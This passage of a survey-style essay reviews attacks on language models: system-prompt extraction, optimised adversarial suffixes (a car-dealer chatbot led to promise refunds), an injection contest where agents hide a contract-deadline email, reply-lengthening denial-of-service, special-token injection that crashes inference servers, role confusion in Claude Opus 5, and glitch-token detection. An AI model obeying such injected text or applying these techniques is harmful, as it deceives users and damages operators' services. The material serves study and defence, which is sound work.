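The same study shows why text overlap can be a poor measure of extraction. In one example, the true prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A supposed copy that tells the agent to *refuse* each of these tasks scores 84 out of 100 on a common overlap measure because most of the words match, while a correct paraphrase scores 27. This matters less for Geiping and colleagues, whose attack aimed at word-for-word repetition, than for most newer studies, which recover paraphrases.

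Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, had an AI agent question 41 commercial models in ordinary language and reported success on all of them. They counted an extraction as successful if the model described its instructions in similar ways when the agent asked in different ways. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word. Another 29% were detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and harmless. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, so consistent answers aren't always true. The 100% success rate is therefore much weaker evidence of leaked secrets than the 90.40% on Llama 2.

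A separate experiment in *Just Ask* is more informative, because the researchers wrote the system prompts and could check the answers. They scored each recovered prompt by how close its meaning was to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The average for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast was 0.72, and telling the models not to reveal the prompt lowered it only to 0.68. Current models evidently still disclose the gist of their instructions, but optimised strings may no longer be the best way to get it. In another test, Zheng and colleagues compared their agent with PLeak, which optimises its queries on a stand-in model. Against GPT-4o, PLeak scored 0.45 and the agent scored 0.73.

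Geiping and colleagues also looked for information about the training data. They reversed the usual aim and searched for strings that would make Llama 2 refuse regardless of the preceding text. These strings were full of words for specific dangers, such as bombs and guns, along with commands to write something. The team took this as a glimpse of the safety training examples, which Meta had kept private. The evidence is indirect because the strings show what the model treats as dangerous, and it may have learned some of those associations before safety training began.

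Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported more direct evidence in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They studied OLMo 2, whose developers had published its training data, so they could compare the model's output with the originals. Developers usually introduce the chat template only after pretraining, so the researchers gave the model only the template's opening tokens and let it continue. It produced questions and answers that often closely matched examples from the 939,000 used in its supervised fine-tuning.

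One generated maths problem differed from a real training example mainly in the wrong answers it offered. An ordinary text comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, well under the usual 0.9 threshold for counting text as memorised, while a comparison of meaning gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by text alone would have missed at least nine tenths of what they extracted. Their method needs no optimiser, but it does require control over the template. Users of closed services don't normally have that control, so the method does not directly apply to those services.

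### Misdirection and diverted agents

In the next group of attacks, someone acts on a false answer. Geiping and colleagues imagine a user who cannot read Chinese and asks a chatbot to translate a Chinese passage they have found. The passage is gibberish, which a Chinese speaker would notice immediately, and the model responds with a web link chosen by the attacker. One link led to a video that was probably in Llama 2's training data. Another was new to the model, and the attack still had an ASR of 100%. Results on other models were erratic, and one attempt on Vicuna produced no working string.

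The best-known example is a car dealer's chatbot, loosely based on reports from December 2023 of people tricking a real one. The system prompt states that all sales are final, that the chatbot's answers are legally binding and that it must never grant a refund. A customer asks for a refund on a $100,000 Honda Civic and adds 64 tokens, optimised to make the chatbot gladly offer a complete refund and ask for the customer's bank details. The ASR was 100%, as it was for most of the other ASCII strings that the team printed for this goal. A string without letters had an ASR of only 9.75%.

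The refund attack had an ASR of 41.18% on the 70-billion-parameter model (a figure caption in the paper has 42.75%). The next table compares models on four of the goals. Its system-prompt row uses the second collection of prompts, and a dash means the paper has no value.

| Goal | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | InternLM 20B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen digits | 100% | – | 100% | – | – |
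| Profanity | up to 100% | 43% | – | 90% | – |
| Repeating the system prompt | 63–82% | 62% | – | – | 40% |
| Refund | up to 100% | – | 41% | 80% | – |

The larger Llama 2 models look somewhat harder to attack, except on the digits. However, each figure for a larger model comes from a single string, and GCG runs vary a great deal, so another run could easily give different figures. The 70-billion-parameter model may have offered a refund in words that only partly matched the target, so the drop from 100% to 41% doesn't mean that it refused in 59% of cases.

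An agent can carry out a refund that a chatbot could only promise. Geiping and colleagues concluded that models like Llama 2 could not be trusted to make decisions on their own. Since then, companies have given much more capable models control of email accounts, code and web browsers, which exposes the models to prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest on such attacks. In 41 scenarios, 464 people tried to divert agents built on 13 leading models. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

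Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. ASR, here successes divided by attempts, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are low rates for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 8 attempts at 8.5%, and after about 140 at 0.5%. Attackers had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation before writing their instructions. On the other hand, the rates may be too low because they include inexperienced participants' early drafts.

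*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on 40 tasks, reported higher figures. A language model acting as judge found that attacks had compromised 19.6% of runs on average, while an automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. These percentages are not comparable with Llama 2's 100%, which measures overlap with a chosen text. The contestants wrote their attacks by hand, without access to the gradients of the closed models, so the contest doesn't show how those models would respond to strings optimised against them.

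### Ending a reply or making it run on

Geiping and colleagues also optimised strings of 16 tokens to make the model output the end token immediately. They drew the surrounding text from a large set of ordinary requests so that the strings would work in any conversation. Most of the strings they printed had an ASR of 100%, including some with no letters, while one made of single characters had 73%. In a chat window, such a string only produces an empty reply, but it could interrupt an agent halfway through a job. Geiping and colleagues note that it could in theory help people stop an agent they had lost control of.

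The opposite goal is a reply that never ends. Each token takes computing time, so an attacker can use very long replies for a denial-of-service attack that runs up a company's bills or slows the service for everyone else. The team had the most success using 64 tokens to make the model say "Hello There" 24 times. This target was simpler and worked better than the obvious one, which is to make the end token unlikely at every position. After repeating the greeting for a while, Llama 2 drifted into gibberish and kept going.

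Without an attack, replies averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 was 178. With the attack, they averaged 6,019 tokens, 47 times as many, and the longest was 7,382. When the software always picked the most probable token instead of sampling, the reply ran to 14,613 tokens. Geiping and colleagues partly blamed the set-up for lacking a stricter limit on reply length.

This attack has not carried over well to newer models. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and compared it with the paper's own attack, which targets a short phrase of doubt at the start of the reply so that the model keeps reconsidering its answer. The table shows the average number of tokens in replies to school maths problems.

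| Model | No attack | Repeated greeting | Chatter Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 424 | 1,159 | 13,346 |
| QwQ 32B | 991 | 829 | 3,298 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 364 | 1,980 |

The greeting attack made the first model's replies 2.7 times as long, although the margin of error was more than half the average, and it made QwQ's replies shorter. It worked best on gpt-oss-20b with another set of problems, making replies about four times as long. Miao and colleagues had a reason to want the older attack to look weak and may not have tuned it as carefully as their own. Even so, none of their results for it is close to the 47-fold increase on Llama 2.

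Their own attack did much better, producing replies up to 31.5 times the normal length. The first model's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, mainly because many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. The newer attack suits reasoning models because they already reconsider their answers, whereas repeating a greeting 24 times is very unlike their normal behaviour.

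Attackers can also get long replies without seeing a model's weights. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for 20-token prompts using only the length of the replies as feedback. They obtained very long replies from eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. On the paid services for which they give a price, finding a successful prompt cost between a few cents and half a dollar. On their own server, five such requests a minute cut its token output to as little as 1% of normal. On a smaller server, a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply made almost no difference, and only a limit of 128 kept the service stable. The stricter limit that Geiping and colleagues recommended may therefore not be enough for an operator with little spare capacity.

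*ThinkTrap* also reports that the attack failed on Llama 2 and other early models, and suggests that these models could not write long replies. That explanation is hard to reconcile with an average of 6,019 tokens on Llama 2. The search method is a more likely reason. Geiping and colleagues used the model's gradients and a specific target text, while a search based only on the length of each reply gets little guidance if almost every reply is short.

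Other attacks increase the computation a model uses while its answer stays correct, so the user may notice nothing unusual. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes OverThink, which places decoy puzzles in public web content. A reasoning model that reads the page also works on the puzzles, which raised the amount of reasoning to as much as 46 times the normal level. The survey reports that another attack, ReasoningBomb, made reasoning models produce an average of 18,759 tokens per reply, six to seven times the normal number.

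### What did not work

Some of Geiping and colleagues' attacks failed because the goal was badly chosen. For example, some strings made Llama 2 refuse in mock-Shakespearean English, and one reply called the user "a scurvy knave" for wanting to spy through a neighbour's webcam.

Optimisers also struggled when limited to very small token sets, such as invisible characters, stacked accents or emoji. The emoji example came from a 2023 prompt-hacking competition, in which entrants had to force a specific reply using only emoji. The researchers had somewhat more success with what they call a collision attack, which finds a string that affects the model in the same way as a given word. They blocked the tokens for "Sam Altman" and found a replacement that made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 tell a joke about OpenAI's chief executive. The attack was moderately hard, and they saw little practical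 use for it.

Of the attacks that failed, an attempt to cause a numerical overflow had the most serious potential consequences. Many models run with 16-bit numbers, and in one common format any value above 65,504 becomes infinite. A server usually processes several users' requests together, so a single overflow might spoil all their replies. If the software then requeued the failed requests, the faulty one could cause the same problem again. Geiping and colleagues couldn't find inputs that pushed values inside the network past the 65,504 limit, but they thought a better optimiser might.

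The effect of a successful attack often ended once the target text was complete. After the insult, a model sometimes returned to its usual manner. Amber-Safe asked the user why they were saying that, apparently mistaking its own words for the user's. In other cases, a model contradicted what it had just written. A model cannot delete text it has already produced, but it can comment on it, which limits the damage in a chat because the user also sees the correction. A correction would help less if an agent had already sent an email or made a payment.

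### Crashing the software

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, that an attacker could crash a model's server without an optimiser. They targeted inference software, which runs a model on a server and shares it among many users. Every special token has a written form, and many tokenizers turn it into the real special token even when it comes from a user. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had warned about this in August 2024 and compared it to SQL injection, in comments that Willison (2024) reproduced in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*.

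Models that accept images use special tokens to mark where the image data belongs. Ding and colleagues sent requests that contained these tokens as text but had no image attached. The software tried to look up the dimensions of the missing image and failed. A single request crashed vLLM, a widely used open-source program, and another crashed Ollama, which people often use to run models on their own computers. TensorRT-LLM, from the chip maker NVIDIA, needed two requests because the first only corrupted its internal state. The same kind of input caused failures on commercial cloud platforms, including Google's and Microsoft's.

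Unlike an adversarial suffix, this is an ordinary software bug, and developers can fix it by checking that the image exists or by treating special tokens in user text as plain text. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option to treat them as plain text, but the researchers found that it was off in almost every open model and that inference software would not start when they turned it on. They reported the problem in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed their platforms. The developers of several open-source programs had not replied, the developers of another said it was not a vulnerability, and Meta thought attackers could only disrupt their own sessions.

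The researchers listed vLLM as fixed too, but the security company Rapid7 lists the bug, CVE-2026-44222, as present from version 0.6.1 and gives 0.20.0 as the first safe version. Ding and colleagues also tested whether special tokens could do more than crash a server. They used a program to send many variations automatically, and found no way to read or alter other users' conversations. However, they had tested the systems only from the outside and thought the question needed closer study.

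## Patterns that recur in the attack strings

GCG chooses tokens only to lower a loss, so it doesn't favour strings that make sense to a person. Geiping and colleagues still found that certain tokens recurred in their strings, and that many strings contained recognisable pieces of code, instructions or foreign languages. They described five patterns: imitation of code, switches of language, confusion about who is speaking, calls to action and appeals to authority. Testers had already discovered some of these tricks by hand.

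### Imitation of code

Geiping and colleagues considered the use of code the broadest of the five patterns. The strings are full of brackets, backslashes and dollar signs, mixed with command names from several programming languages, but they aren't valid programs in any of them. One string that made Llama 2 swear contains the command for defining new commands in LaTeX, a typesetting system, followed by the insult in brackets. Another starts with an instruction that web servers use to rewrite addresses. The strings for extracting system prompts contain terms for displaying information, such as "stack trace", the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes. One of the most frequent tokens was the name of a website that hosts code libraries. It often came at the end of a string, and the team thought it made the model more likely to follow the request.

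The model then seems to carry out a program instead of holding a conversation. The clearest example comes from Hermes-Solar, a chat model with 10.7 billion parameters. The string contained the insult, partly in capitals, followed by the word "style" and a programming term for converting text to lower case. The reply gave the insult in lower case, which matched the optimiser's target, and then repeated the words after it, also in lower case. If the target was only the insult, the optimiser was not selecting for those extra words, so the model may have been applying the command to the whole text. It may also have simply copied the string and kept to the lower case it had started in.

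Geiping and colleagues suggest that this works because a model learns different rules for code and for conversation. In conversation, safety fine-tuning has made swearing unlikely. In code, the next text should follow from the program, so running a command that contains a swear word should print that word. Safety training also consists largely of conversations, so it may have less influence on text that looks like a program. Developers can't easily solve this by leaving code out of the training data, because people want models that can write code and much of the web mixes code with ordinary language.

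### Confusion about who is speaking

The team calls this pattern role hacking, and it takes two forms. In one, the string imitates the markers between speakers. Llama 2's chat template marks the user's turn with [INST], short for "instruction", and a token from this marker was among the most frequent in the attacks. The strings contain inexact copies of the marker, with a different bracket or a misplaced slash.

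In the other form, the string opens brackets or quotation marks without closing them, and the model closes them in its reply. Under several of the profanity attacks, Llama 2 wrote the insult, then a run of closing brackets, and then a remark in its usual voice, such as that it wasn't sure whether the user was serious. In one case, the brackets were followed by a quiz question about the meaning of life and then the label "Answer". In another, the model swore and then asked why "this rule" was not allowed, which is more like a user's question about the code than an assistant's reply.

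Writers and programmers nearly always close the brackets they open, and even GPT-2 had learned to predict this. If a user's message ends with several brackets open, the most likely continuation is the rest of that message, and the marker that starts the assistant's turn has to outweigh that prediction. If it doesn't, the model continues the user's text, where its training in how an assistant should reply may have less effect. This would also explain why closing the brackets often returns replies to normal.

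There is better evidence that the text itself can override the markers. Ye and colleagues, who used probes to show that user messages still register as user text inside tool-output markers, also examined a conversation about gardening with the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the final answers. The average for the reasoning passages was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user markers.

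Long system prompts tend to lose their influence, and Ye and colleagues found that their probe scored tokens as less like system text the further they were from the start. Inserting extra system markers along the way didn't change this. Agents also obeyed injected commands more often when the probe scored those commands as more like user text, which links the scores to model behaviour. These experiments all used readable text, so they support the general idea that a model infers the speaker from the text itself, but they don't show that an open bracket in an optimised string affects that inference.

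### Languages, orders and names

Many strings switch languages partway through. One that extracts system prompts includes the German word for "first", which indicates the part of the conversation to repeat. Another, for the model InternLM, combines a misspelt version of the insult with a few words about English and Danish. InternLM replied with the insult and described it as the Danish equivalent of English punk slang, as though someone had asked for a translation.

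The foreign words the optimiser selected were mostly German, Russian and Chinese, which are common in training data. The usual explanation for foreign-language attacks, that the model has had little safety training in the language, fits rare languages best. The allowed tokens also affect which languages appear, since an ASCII-only string can include most German words but no Russian or Chinese characters. A German word may also be just a substitute for an English one with the same meaning.

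Calls to action are the least surprising pattern and resemble a garbled version of what a person might type. The string, often misspelled or in a mixture of languages, tells the model to do a specific task, such as writing something repeatedly or answering yes. The model complies, presumably because fine-tuning has taught it to follow instructions.

The appeals to authority appear mainly in the refund attacks on the car dealer's chatbot. These strings contain the first names of invented people, often next to a verb such as "asks" or "offer", and the chatbot agrees to the refund. Geiping and colleagues think Llama 2's fine-tuning had too few examples of persuasion, so the model complies when someone seems to vouch for a request.

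This is the least convincing of the five readings. A first name carries little authority, and similar names appear in strings meant only to make the model end its reply, which doesn't require persuasion. A name followed by "asks" also looks like a line from a script or an interview, so it could instead be an example of role confusion, with the name labelling a new speaker.

### How much the patterns explain

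The team chose these labels by looking at strings that already worked, so the labels are weak evidence of what made the strings work. People easily see patterns in noise, and these patterns are harder to make out in longer strings. GCG's bias towards distant embeddings could also make a token recur even if it isn't especially useful.

Brackets do seem to be more than noise. For one experiment, Geiping and colleagues drew up a list of tokens typical of code, consisting of brackets, dots and keywords such as "insert". It covers 1,399 tokens, or 5.5% of the ASCII set, so a random string of 64 tokens would contain three or four of them. In the actual attacks, brackets and other punctuation formed one of the three most prominent groups of tokens. (Pieces of Llama 2's turn marker and glitch tokens also stood out.)

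When the team banned these tokens, the strings for extracting system prompts became less effective but still worked. A slightly smaller vocabulary is unlikely to account for the drop, so some of the banned tokens probably helped the attack. But the ban covered brackets as well as keywords, and brackets are central to both imitating code and confusing roles, so we can't tell from this result which of those tactics matters more. Banning only the keywords would have been more informative.

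The other restricted sets give a little evidence about which patterns matter. A string without letters can't contain keywords, foreign words, orders or names, yet such strings extracted system prompts slightly better than ASCII strings did. Three of the five patterns are evidently unnecessary for this goal, and the code-like part can only be brackets and other symbols. In the refund attack, however, the one printed string without letters mostly failed, while a string of words without brackets succeeded every time.

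So the useful ingredients depend on the goal, perhaps because of where the model finds the text to copy. The refund attack aims at a particular English sentence, and its strings give the model scrambled pieces of that sentence to copy, which symbols can't do. But to make the model repeat its system prompt, a string only has to cue it to copy text already in the context.

Geiping and colleagues present the patterns only as a description of current attacks and write that they see no evidence that any of them is necessary. The optimiser seems able to produce the same output in several ways, depending on which tokens are allowed. If a developer trained a model to resist one pattern, the next search might produce attack strings without it.

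### Unfinished messages and Claude Opus 5

Role confusion is easier to study when it happens without an optimiser. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that end-of-sequence tokens in a prompt were enough to make 16 open models less reliable at refusing harmful requests. A case of role confusion from July 2026 involved no special tokens.

On 27 July, users of X noticed that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 gave bizarre replies to certain nearly empty messages. Some replies started mid-sentence. One user suggested that a row of dashes made the model treat the user's turn as unfinished. The next day, the blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) published a study based on 649 calls to the model through Amazon's cloud service and 720 through Anthropic's own. The blogger had Claude run the experiments and draft the analysis, and had an OpenAI model check the results.

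With no system prompt, a message of three hyphens often produced a complete story, essay or technical specification. Replies to ten identical requests ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens. The next table shows average reply lengths for some of the messages, each based on only a handful of calls.

| Message | Average reply (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Two hash signs | 1,849 |
| Three hyphens | 1,326 |
| Three equals signs | 464 |
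| Three asterisks | 254 |
| Two hyphens | 96 |
| One hyphen | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

Austin's Nerdy Things concluded that the trigger was Markdown, a simple way of formatting text in which hash signs start a heading and three hyphens draw a dividing line. The HTML code for the same line had no effect. The rule isn't exact, because a lone quotation marker and a list number are valid Markdown but triggered nothing, and a row of equals signs was a trigger even with no text above it, when it isn't a Markdown element. It fits the results better to say that the message looked like part of a document with more to come.

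A fault in the software that writes out the chat template could also have produced replies that begin mid-sentence. To test this, the blogger sent the start of a file header, cut off after the word "post". Replies began with "_id", "_title" and "_categories", which turn the user's last word into longer labels such as "post_title". A template fault would not depend on the exact word the user had typed, so this is good evidence that the model was continuing the user's text. When an ordinary English sentence broke off mid-word, Opus 5 pointed out in all 12 trials that the message seemed incomplete, but when a title in a file header broke off mid-word, it continued the text.

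Two other accounts give a similar explanation. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post, describes a short phrase saying that text would appear below, with nothing after it. The poster first suspected that Claude was revealing other people's prompts, but concluded that it was completing an unfinished message as a pretrained model would. Ye and colleagues point out that a model without roles might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because questions often appear in lists. When users asked Claude why it had written the strange text, it consistently replied that the text had come from them.

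The researcher Luke Nicholls generated several hundred such replies for *What Claude Saw Below* (2026) and also thought a leak very unlikely. Many replies contained details of his life that were in Claude's saved memory, and the supposed users wrote in phrases Claude often uses. The behaviour occurred on Opus 5 and the previous model, Opus 4.8. From 2 August Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably on Opus 5, so Anthropic may have changed something. He noted in August that Anthropic had made no public comment, and the company does not appear to have explained the behaviour since.

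Claude sometimes made the opposite mistake and treated its own text as the user's. In one of the blog's experiments, Opus 5 made up a message from a user who was learning to bake mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, and broke it off mid-sentence. It then reasoned about what the user had probably meant to ask and gave advice on the dough. Such errors were rare but not new. In April, Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, had described Claude giving itself instructions in a coding tool and then insisting that they came from him.

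Opinions differ on whether safety training still held in these replies. Austin's Nerdy Things thought it did, partly because the model rejected an attempt to give it a different identity. Nicholls found that Claude, when writing as itself, never complied with the harmful requests it had invented for its imaginary users. But it also wrote disturbing scenes it would normally avoid, so he did not accept that its safeguards were intact. Anthropic's own evaluation had found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on harmful requests, so a model can evidently do well on such tests and still lose track of whose turn it is.

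Opus 5's response to three hyphens strongly resembles the case of Llama 2's closing brackets, since in both the user's text contains an unfinished structure and the model completes it. But an optimised string can make Llama 2 produce a chosen output almost every time, whereas nobody could predict what Opus 5 would write after the hyphens.

Without a system prompt, Opus 5 wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials, depending on the settings. With a one-line system prompt saying that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it never did so in 24 trials. Even using the lower figure of 7 in 12, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A prompt that only called the model a helpful assistant did not prevent this, and with reasoning turned off, the model still wrote a document in 9 of 12 trials.

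The behaviour that people called a glitch has nothing to do with glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model never properly learned. Hyphens and hash signs are among the most common symbols in training text, so Opus 5 must have seen them many times. It also handled them normally once the system prompt mentioned a conversation, and a system prompt cannot repair such an entry.

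## What glitch tokens are, and how they are found and repaired

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered glitch tokens by accident while searching for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce a chosen output, an early attempt at what GCG does. To see whether tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings, they used k-means clustering, which divides points into groups and finds the centre of each. Most groups made sense, but the token nearest the centre was often an unrelated string such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" or "cloneembedreportprint". The same strings appeared in run after run because their embeddings were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in the vocabulary.

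When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182" and stalled on most of the other glitch tokens. An older OpenAI model, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Some replies varied between runs, even at a setting that should always give the same reply. One reader suggested that the arithmetic on OpenAI's servers was imprecise enough to shift probabilities by about 1%, which could change the token chosen when two are almost equally likely.

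Rumbelow and Watkins then tested every token in the vocabulary with similar requests and found 374 that caused problems. They called about 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, which ChatGPT completed instead of repeating exactly. It repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", for example. Some tests count these milder cases as glitch tokens and others don't.

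In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) also tested three models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt showed three correct repetitions and left the fourth for the model to complete.

| Model | 85 strange tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

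The models had little difficulty copying the nonsense strings, even though they had never seen them. A tokenizer splits a random string into short, common tokens, but it encodes "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token. The follow-up also showed that closeness to the average embedding is not a reliable sign of a glitch token, since the glitch tokens in GPT-2 XL tended to be furthest from the average.

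### How a vocabulary acquires tokens that the model never learns

In the comments on the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were usernames on its leaderboard, and the most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. One reader proposed that the text used to build the tokenizer contained these comments, and that a later filter removed them from the model's training data. This explanation comes from an outsider, but it fits another reader's observation that ChatGPT sometimes treated the usernames as numbers. The training data may still have included the usernames a few times, alongside the forum's numbers.

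The problem starts with the tokenizer, which developers build before they train the model, usually from a smaller collection of text than the model's training data. Byte-pair encoding creates a token for any string frequent enough in that collection, even if every occurrence comes from one document. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found examples in StarCoder2, a family of code models whose developers published the tokenizer's data. Several long tokens of mock Latin came from one document that repeated the string to illustrate long variable names in Java. One file of Wordle solutions, sorted by dialect, produced tokens for Swiss German words.

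The model then trains on different text. If a string is missing from it, the token never appears in the input and its embedding receives no gradient. Only weight decay can still change the embedding. This is a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate η and a decay setting λ, an unused embedding that starts at e₀ has the following value after T steps:

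e = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ × e₀

For example, if η is 0.0003, λ is 0.1 and training takes 100,000 steps, the embedding shrinks to about a twentieth of its original length. Some developers don't apply weight decay to embeddings, in which case an unused embedding keeps its random starting value. Either way, the embedding holds no information about the token's meaning or spelling.

The vectors that score possible next tokens behave differently, because every token gets a score at every step. Suppose the model's final vector is x and the model gives probability p to a token that is not the next one. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's vector is p × x, so training moves the vector a little in the direction of −x. A token that is missing from the data is never the right answer, so its vector always moves this way and its score keeps falling. Unused tokens therefore drift in roughly the same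 direction. GPT-2 and a minority of newer models use a single table for both the input embeddings and these output vectors, which are then called tied embeddings.

A model that has to repeat an untrained token receives an embedding that contains no useful information, and it has learned never to write that token. It could still write the string with smaller tokens, but the embedding doesn't indicate which letters to use.

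Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer support this explanation. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B trained its tokenizer and the model on the same text, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in its vocabulary of about 50,000, or 0.02%. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and about 0.35% of its tokens were under-trained. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 under-trained tokens, compared with 49 in GPT-2 medium. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

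Under-trained tokens also have causes other than mismatched data. Some are leftovers of merging, such as "TheNitrome", a step toward "TheNitromeFan", and "safeguar" in the tokenizer of Sennrich and colleagues. Others represent single bytes that never occur in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Configuration mistakes add more. In Cohere's Command R models, for example, developers had added by hand over 1,400 emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produced.

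### Finding them in the weights

Land and Bartolo's method works on any model with public weights. It first turns each token into text and tokenizes that text again. If the result is different from the original token, the original is unreachable, meaning no typed text can produce it. The method sets aside these tokens and those that contain only part of a character.

It then ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained they look. In a model with separate input and output tables, the measure is the length, or norm, of the input embedding, since weight decay leaves unused embeddings short. In a model with tied embeddings, the researchers pick some tokens that are certain to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and average their vectors to get a reference u. The measure for a token with vector e is its cosine distance from u:

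distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

The distance is 0 if e and u point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so a small distance is suspicious.

The last step tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would lead the model to write almost any normal token. A token counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. To check whether 2% was enough, Land and Bartolo ran this test on all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo. They confirmed 191 as under-trained, and the search limited to 2% had found 175 of these. OLMo's developers supplied figures on how often each token occurred in training, and the measures used to rank tokens by suspicion tracked these figures closely, even for common tokens.

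In most models, under-trained tokens made up about 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The share was lower in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (20 of 32,000 tokens, or 0.06%) and higher in Gemma 2B (3,161 of 256,000, or 1.2%). Llama 2's under-trained tokens were mostly long non-English words, such as the Dutch "Mediabestanden", and several also appear in Geiping and colleagues' attack strings.

The weights of closed models aren't public, but anyone can ask the models to repeat a string. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens that Land and Bartolo already knew from open models with the same tokenizer. Mistral's closed "medium" model also failed on strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which supported earlier signs that Mistral had based it on Llama 2. Willison (2025) highlighted a similar exploration of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, in which the models mistook the token "Nameeee" for an emoji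 or a mathematical expression.

The length of an embedding can be hard to interpret. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, about 936 of the 201,088 embeddings are very short. Apart from one odd sequence of bytes, these belong to reserved special tokens and to single bytes, most of which never occur in ordinary text. By this measure, the vocabulary has almost no neglected words. But when GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer, was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". It had evidently learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it, so the token can't have been entirely absent from its training data.

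Other odd tokens in gpt-oss have unusually long embeddings, including Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. In a test, GPT-5 and gpt-oss had to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and name the language of each. They recognised some but failed on many, while a Claude model with a different tokenizer got them all right. Recognising a token suggests that it occurred in the training data. The OpenAI models also did better on strings with more search results on GitHub (rank correlation 0.448). That could mean OpenAI trained on text from GitHub, or only that those strings are more common across the internet.

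The main objection to this kind of analysis is that several factors affect an embedding's length. A short embedding is a sign of too little training only if the developers applied weight decay in the usual way and kept the input and output tables separate. A long one could result from frequent use, a late stage of training or something else. Researchers can therefore use embedding lengths to choose which tokens to test, but not to establish why a model mishandles them.

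### Finding them through behaviour

Other methods define a glitch token by what the model does with it. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used three tests that later work has adopted. The model must repeat the token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. For "Hello", the correct answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. If the model fails any of the three tests, the token counts as a glitch token. The researchers tested seven models with three tokenizers, whose vocabularies add up to 182,517 tokens, and found 7,895 glitch tokens, or 4.3%.

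In one of their examples, a missing space triggered such an error. An OpenAI model gave a suitable answer to a question about the game studio "Nitrome", which its tokenizer splits into "Nit" and "rome". Without the space between "The" and "Nitrome", the tokenizer produced "TheNitrome" as one token, and the model started talking about curry.

Testing a whole vocabulary takes a long time, so Li and colleagues built GlitchHunter, which relies on glitch tokens tending to have similar embeddings. It links tokens with similar embeddings in a graph, divides the graph into clusters, tests the clusters and repeats the process on the suspicious ones. This took about 80% less time than testing every token. Its precision reached 99.44%, so almost every token it flagged was a glitch token, but its average recall was 63.20%, so it missed more than a third of all glitch tokens. It is likely to miss those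 that lie outside the clusters.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, looked for uncertainty instead. They asked the model to repeat a token t and calculated the entropy of its prediction, where P(v) is the probability it gives to each vocabulary entry v:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

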